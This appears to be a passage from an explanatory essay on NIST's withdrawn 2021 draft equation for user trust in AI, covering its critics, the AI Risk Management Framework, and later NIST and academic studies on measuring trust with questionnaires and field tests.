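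A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* of an AI tool for diagnosing skin disease provided stronger evidence on ordinary explanations. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care physicians. When the tool was right, explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13%. But a persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. Non-experts also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's account, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

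Physicians mostly resisted wrong advice. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports that their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the tool's prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With explanations, the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. A persuasive explanation would thus pose a greater risk to a patient using such a tool at home than to the doctor in the draft, yet a better explainability score raises trust for both in the equation.

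Lakkaraju proposed adding numbers, because trust slowly calibrates once people know how good an explanation is. The evidence is mixed. In its coverage of the draft, VentureBeat described an IBM experiment in which people predicted someone's annual income with help from an AI system. Seeing the system's confidence scores raised their trust but didn't improve their decisions, perhaps because they knew too little to correct the system's errors. Doctors know things about their patients that a program may not, which could explain why numbers helped in one experiment and not the other. Statements of uncertainty can also reduce reliance on language models, according to research cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

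The experts who saw the misleading explanation presumably thought the bail program was fairer than it really was. To represent this, the formula would need the missing term for the user's belief and a link from the explanation to that belief. These are bigger changes than adding a tenth characteristic, but the formula would still describe only one user and one system.

### People outside the model

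The patient is harder to fit into the model. The Future of Life Institute distinguished people who use AI for themselves, like the student, from those who use it on someone else's behalf, like the doctor. It expected the stakes to be higher in the second case because a provider's decisions often affect several people. A patient may also distrust the doctor, even if the doctor trusts the program.

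The draft contains a partial answer. The doctor rates explainability 10 because she will have to explain the diagnosis to the patient, and the risk rating of 10 presumably reflects the danger to the patient. That may be enough to predict the doctor's own trust. But the draft leaves out the patient's trust, even though the abstract describes the user as "the human affected by the AI". In the medical example, the user and the person affected are different people.

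The institute proposed making User Trust Potential (UTP) cover both the doctor and the patient. This would muddle the concept, because a patient's distrust of a doctor is not a readiness to trust AI. A second calculation for the patient, with a term for trust in the doctor, would be cleaner and would extend the model to three parties.

Os Keyes, a PhD student at the University of Washington, objected to the whole two-party design in *Standard Evasions*, an essay in the technology magazine Real Life. According to its subtitle, government agencies measure trust "without considering whether the AI is trustworthy". This is wrong about the draft. Stanton and Jensen distinguish trust from trustworthiness, present their paper as a complement to NIST's work on trustworthiness, and point out that people may not trust a system that deserves it. The nine values are measurements, so a developer could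 raise the trust score by making the program safer.

Keyes also describes the two example users as a middle-aged lady who doesn't use computers and a hip young programmer. The woman is a doctor with more AI experience than the man, a student who isn't described as a programmer. The essay also wrongly supposes that Stanton and Jensen convert age or gender into numbers. But Keyes had reason to dislike their choice of an older woman with low technical competence and a younger man with high competence.

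The criticism is stronger when applied to the draft's purpose. Stanton and Jensen hope to enable "use and acceptance of this promising technology by large parts of the population". Because the equation has no calibration step, a company could advertise a high score for a system that people trust too much.

Keyes's best argument is about the companies behind AI systems. A person who asks Alexa for music is also dealing with Amazon, which collects data from the exchange. Keyes and two colleagues had interviewed trans people about voice assistants and found that they expected the assistants to work but objected to the aims Apple and Amazon had for them. Greater reliability would not reassure someone with this worry, and might make it worse.

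A loyalty score could capture some of this, since it would reflect a user's suspicion of Amazon. It would not meet Keyes's larger demand for democratic control over what companies build and whom it serves. Keyes considers trust a political matter that a technical standards agency can't settle. Stanton and Jensen could fairly answer that they set out to describe users' attitudes, not to decide which systems should exist, but this answer is less convincing because they also made acceptance the goal.

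Keyes also argues that people who use a system may be "not trusting but trapped". Some employers impose software that tracks workers' pace and fire those who fall behind, so workers' use of it doesn't show that they trust it. The equation allows for such workers because it yields a level of trust, not a prediction of use, but they are counterexamples to the abstract's inference from reliance to trust. Everett and colleagues report evidence that some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, while others call AI untrustworthy and still revise their moral judgements on its advice.

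Some people never use the AI system that affects them. Grant and Xu (2021), writing for the ACLU in *Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Starts With Institutional Reform*, noted that NIST's draft on bias planned to consult experts and "end users" but left out people in pretrial detention and families in the child welfare system. They said NIST was asking the public to become more trusting when institutions should have to prove themselves. The trust model has the same gap. If a judge uses a program to decide on bail, the defendant may go to jail because of it. The equation can't produce a score for the defendant's trust in the program, because it multiplies by the usability of an interface the defendant never sees.

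## The draft's withdrawal, the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's later trust studies

On July 29, 2021, one day before the comment period on the trust draft closed, NIST asked the public for help with a much larger project, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The framework would be a voluntary guide for organizations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI systems.

### From the 2019 plan to the withdrawal

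Both projects go back to the federal plan for AI standards that NIST published in August 2019. The draft took most of its nine characteristics from that plan. Stanton and Jensen note that privacy was added later, which implies that the other eight were already in the plan.

The draft doesn't seem to have begun as part of the framework. A leftover file link in its list of tables includes the date September 2, 2020, so Stanton apparently had a version four months before the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law in January 2021. NIST cites two congressional instructions in its request, published in the Federal Register (2021): Section 5301 of that act and a House report on the 2021 budget. Congress wanted NIST to develop the framework with the private and public sectors.

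NIST hoped the framework would supply agreed definitions of trust and trustworthiness, but in its request it already said that trust comes from building AI systems that align with society's core values and minimize harm. Stanton and Jensen had argued that this isn't enough, because a system can meet all its requirements and still fail to win its users' trust. For two days, NIST was accepting comments on both its request and Stanton and Jensen's draft.

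NIST released a concept paper for the framework in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022. It withdrew the trust draft on January 4, 2023, and published the framework as AI RMF 1.0 on January 26.

The withdrawal notice gives no reason. According to the notice, the withdrawal takes effect immediately and the document remains available "solely for historical purposes". It includes a standard warning that another publication may have replaced the document, but it lists no replacement. The dates are the only evidence linking the withdrawal to the framework. The framework also doesn't explain how a user comes to trust a system, which was the draft's purpose.

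### What the framework shares with the draft

The characteristics of trustworthy AI changed little between the draft and the framework:

| Draft, March 2021 | Request for information, July 2021 | AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Valid and reliable |
| Reliability | Reliability | Valid and reliable |
| Resiliency | Robustness; security (resilience) | Secure and resilient |
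| Security | Security (resilience) | Secure and resilient |
| Objectivity | Mitigation of harmful bias; fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Explainability | Explainability and interpretability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Safety | Safety | Safe |
| Accountability | Accountability; transparency | Accountable and transparent |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |

The framework merges the draft's nine characteristics into seven, adding transparency and replacing objectivity with fairness. Neither list includes loyalty, which the Future of Life Institute wanted NIST to add to the draft.

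This overlap is poor evidence that the draft influenced the framework. The draft took its characteristics from the 2019 plan, which NIST also cites in its request for information, so the two lists would look alike even if nobody working on the framework had read the draft. The framework also shares the idea behind pertinence, that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting, but this is a fairly obvious point that Muir had already made about automation in 1994.

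The one documented link between the draft and the framework is the Future of Life Institute's response to NIST's framework consultation, which used the draft's terms "pertinence" and "sufficiency". AI RMF 1.0 doesn't adopt those terms and has no equation for trust.

The framework briefly discusses perception. It notes that the people who design a system may see its characteristics differently from those who deploy it. An appendix on human-AI interaction adds that people interpret a system's output and explanations differently depending on their preferences, traits and skills. Stanton and Jensen would agree with this. But the framework leaves organizations to manage these differences and contains no method for measuring how much a user trusts a system.

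NIST added a companion document on generative AI to the framework in July 2024. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which concerns how users form trust. NIST still listed an AI RMF team in September 2026. By then it had begun replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, as an executive order of September 29 required.

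### Asking people how much they trust AI

The draft's influence on NIST's later trust research is much easier to establish, because NIST calls the project behind it "foundational work" for its research on measuring user trust. Jensen continued in this area. NIST lists four later publications under Jensen's name in *Search Publications by* and on the staff page *Theodore Jensen (Fed)*, and Stanton is not an author of any of them.

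The new research began with a questionnaire in which people report how much they trust a system, whereas the draft calculates trust from the system's characteristics. This was a sensible place to start, because testing the calculation requires something like these reports to compare it with.

A 2021 review found 30 questionnaires for measuring trust in technology, according to McGrath and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. The most widely used dates from 2000, when Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published 12 statements about automated systems, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

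According to George Mason University's database of trust scales, the Jian questionnaire's creators tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they derived the statements from the words. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The groups of words they used also seem to match the ones people associated with trust in other people, although the questionnaire is meant to measure trust in machines.

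In *Means to an End* (2025), Jensen and colleagues examined whether questionnaires like this work for AI. According to NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, federal employees and members of the public imagined using AI systems in various contexts, then reported their trust and other things that theory links to trust. In both samples, the trust scores were mostly related to the expected causes and effects of trust.

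NIST's *Questionnaire Exploring Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a filing for what appears to be the public half of the study, describes the plan in more detail. NIST wanted to recruit 1,200 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assign 200 to each of six versions of the survey. Three versions used the Jian questionnaire. The other three used what NIST calls "Scale Malle", presumably the psychologist Bertram Malle's, which covers moral qualities such as sincerity as well as competence. For each questionnaire, one version left out the AI system's accuracy, one gave it as 75%, and one as 99%. Each person would read up to four short descriptions of AI systems, according to NIST's *Information Sheet for Research Study*, which names Jensen as principal investigator.

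McGrath and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, ran a similar test of the Jian questionnaire. In their first study, 270 Americans each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. Half read that the system performed well and half that it performed badly. Trust scores in the two groups differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. Detecting such an obvious difference is a minimum requirement for a trust questionnaire, and the Jian questionnaire met it for all three systems.

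The second study, with another 270 people, varied integrity, meaning whether the system operates fairly and in line with the user's goals. Trust differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, at least as much as when performance varied. This supports the Future of Life Institute's complaint about loyalty, since the draft's nine characteristics barely cover whose goals a system serves.

In both studies, trust scores and the other variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the system. That figure probably makes the questionnaire look better than it is, because people rated their trust moments before answering questions about whether they would follow the system's recommendation, so the two sets of answers were likely to agree. McGrath and colleagues also caution that people don't always act on their intentions. The studies therefore show that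 the questionnaire captures an attitude, but experiments with real systems are needed to test whether that attitude leads to reliance.

### One scale or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. McGrath and colleagues found that the statements people rated alike fell into two groups, roughly corresponding to trust and distrust. They couldn't rule out that the split arose because people respond differently to negatively worded statements, whatever those statements are about. They concluded that the overall score was still a good measure of trust.

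Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the same questionnaire in a preregistered online experiment. Their 1,485 participants watched people interact with a trustworthy or an untrustworthy AI system, either a self-driving car or a chatbot. They also found that trust and distrust were distinct and recommended measuring both. The aim in Scharowski's dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, is for people to trust and distrust a system as much as its trustworthiness warrants.

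The three research teams broadly agree that automation questionnaires can measure trust in AI, but a single average may hide a mix of trust and distrust, as may the draft's single scale from 0 to 1. A radiologist who values a program but checks all its results could get a middling score on the Jian questionnaire, and so could one who has no strong feelings about the program. Separate scores for trust and distrust would distinguish the two.

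McGrath and colleagues also produced a version with only three statements, about whether people feel confident in the system, find it reliable and think they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, it performed about as well as the full questionnaire. It also detected differences in integrity, although none of the three statements is about integrity. Researchers can repeat the short version often without interrupting the task. Bashir had wanted the model to reflect how people learn from experience, and measuring trust after each success or failure would provide the data for that.

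All these questionnaires measure trust as a whole. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* measures something closer to the draft's Perceived Technical Trustworthiness (PTT). In that preprint, 752 people in the UK rated the large language model they used on eight characteristics. Their ratings give a number for what users believe about the system, which Stanton and Jensen's formula lacks.

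The eight ratings formed a single dimension, so people who rated their model highly in one respect tended to rate it highly in the others. If that holds generally, the pertinence weights matter less than Stanton and Jensen supposed, because almost any set of weights gives a similar total when ratings rise and fall together. But I expect the ratings to diverge when a system has one glaring fault, which is also when the draft's sum goes wrong.

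### From questionnaires to field tests

NIST used the findings from its trust study to write questions for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program that evaluates AI applications at three levels. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims and whether its guardrails work. In red teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. Field testing, which includes the trust questions, examines what happens when people use it normally. Five organizations took part in the pilot. Jensen co-wrote the pilot report and a later manual for planning such evaluations.

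The field tests could fill the largest gap in the questionnaire studies, whose participants only read about AI systems or watched other people use them. Field-test participants can report how much they trust an application they have just used, and researchers can compare those reports with the participants' behavior and the application's performance. That comparison would show whether their trust was calibrated, which the draft's equation can't show.

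Some of NIST's other work is relevant to objections to the draft. In 2022, its researchers interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts about their perceptions of AI. Ethics was a central theme, and it came up largely through the idea that people make and use AI. This resembles Keyes's argument that someone who talks to Alexa is also dealing with Amazon. NIST has also developed a worksheet for describing how an organization uses AI, with space for both direct and indirect users. In the draft's medical example, the patient would be an indirect user.

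NIST's newest proposal is the TEVV-Athlon Framework (NIST AI 200-2), a draft that was open for comment until October 6, 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. The organization puts its AI system through "events" and uses "tools" to collect data on "blocks", which relate to what it wants to measure. For example, a hospital might run a supervised trial of a diagnostic program on one ward, record how often the doctors followed wrong advice, and give them a trust questionnaire afterwards.

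This approach is much more modest than the equation. The organization decides which effects on people matter and how to measure them, so the method doesn't need a general theory of how trust arises. But two hospitals could choose different measures and get results that can't be compared.

### The seven questions and the equation

The later studies make the most progress on the draft's question about which attributes define User Trust Potential (UTP). McGrath and colleagues measured people's general readiness to trust machines separately from their readiness to trust other people. Readiness to trust machines was usually related to trust in the AI system, while readiness to trust people mostly was not. Stanton and Jensen were therefore probably right to define UTP in terms of AI, even though they took the idea from research on trust between people.

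Their inclusion of age and gender seems less well supported. In the first two studies, age, gender and education together did not significantly predict whether people intended to use any of the systems. With only about 90 people per system, the studies could have missed small effects, and intending to use a system is not the same as trusting it.

These studies leave the two questions about user experience open because participants read descriptions of AI systems and had no interface to judge as easy or frustrating. The studies also don't settle how to measure pertinence or rate risk. McGrath and colleagues confirmed only that people saw some risk in the situations described, and AI RMF 1.0 leaves organizations to decide how much risk they will tolerate. NIST's survey versions with 75% and 99% accuracy come closest to addressing the questions about sufficiency, since they could show how much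 users value higher accuracy.

None of these studies was designed to test the equation, but one result is relevant to its use of multiplication. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, readiness to trust machines was consistently related to trust only when the system performed well. Multiplication would produce this pattern. If a system's perceived trustworthiness is 0.8, raising UTP from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.4 to trust, but if it is 0.2, the same change adds only 0.1. McGrath and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people's reactions to a failing system depend more on whether they expect machines to be perfect. Each group also had only about 45 people, so the result is weak evidence at best.

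The NIST survey design could provide a better test of the formula. The formula predicts that the doctor in the draft's medical example would trust the diagnostic program about 5% more if she learned that it was 99% accurate instead of 75% and nothing else changed. For the student with the music recommender, it predicts an increase of about 9%. It also predicts that, with equal weights, a given gain in accuracy adds a fifth as much to trust at a risk of 10 as at a risk of 2. Researchers could check this by describing the same system in a high-stakes and a low-stakes setting and varying its accuracy in both.

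A questionnaire could test the ceiling on trust even more simply. If "not at all" on the Jian questionnaire counts as 0 and "extremely" as 1, the formula implies that nobody facing a risk of 10 can score above 1.6 out of 7, however good the system is. One group of doctors who scored higher than that for a well-tested diagnostic program, at the same risk, would refute it.
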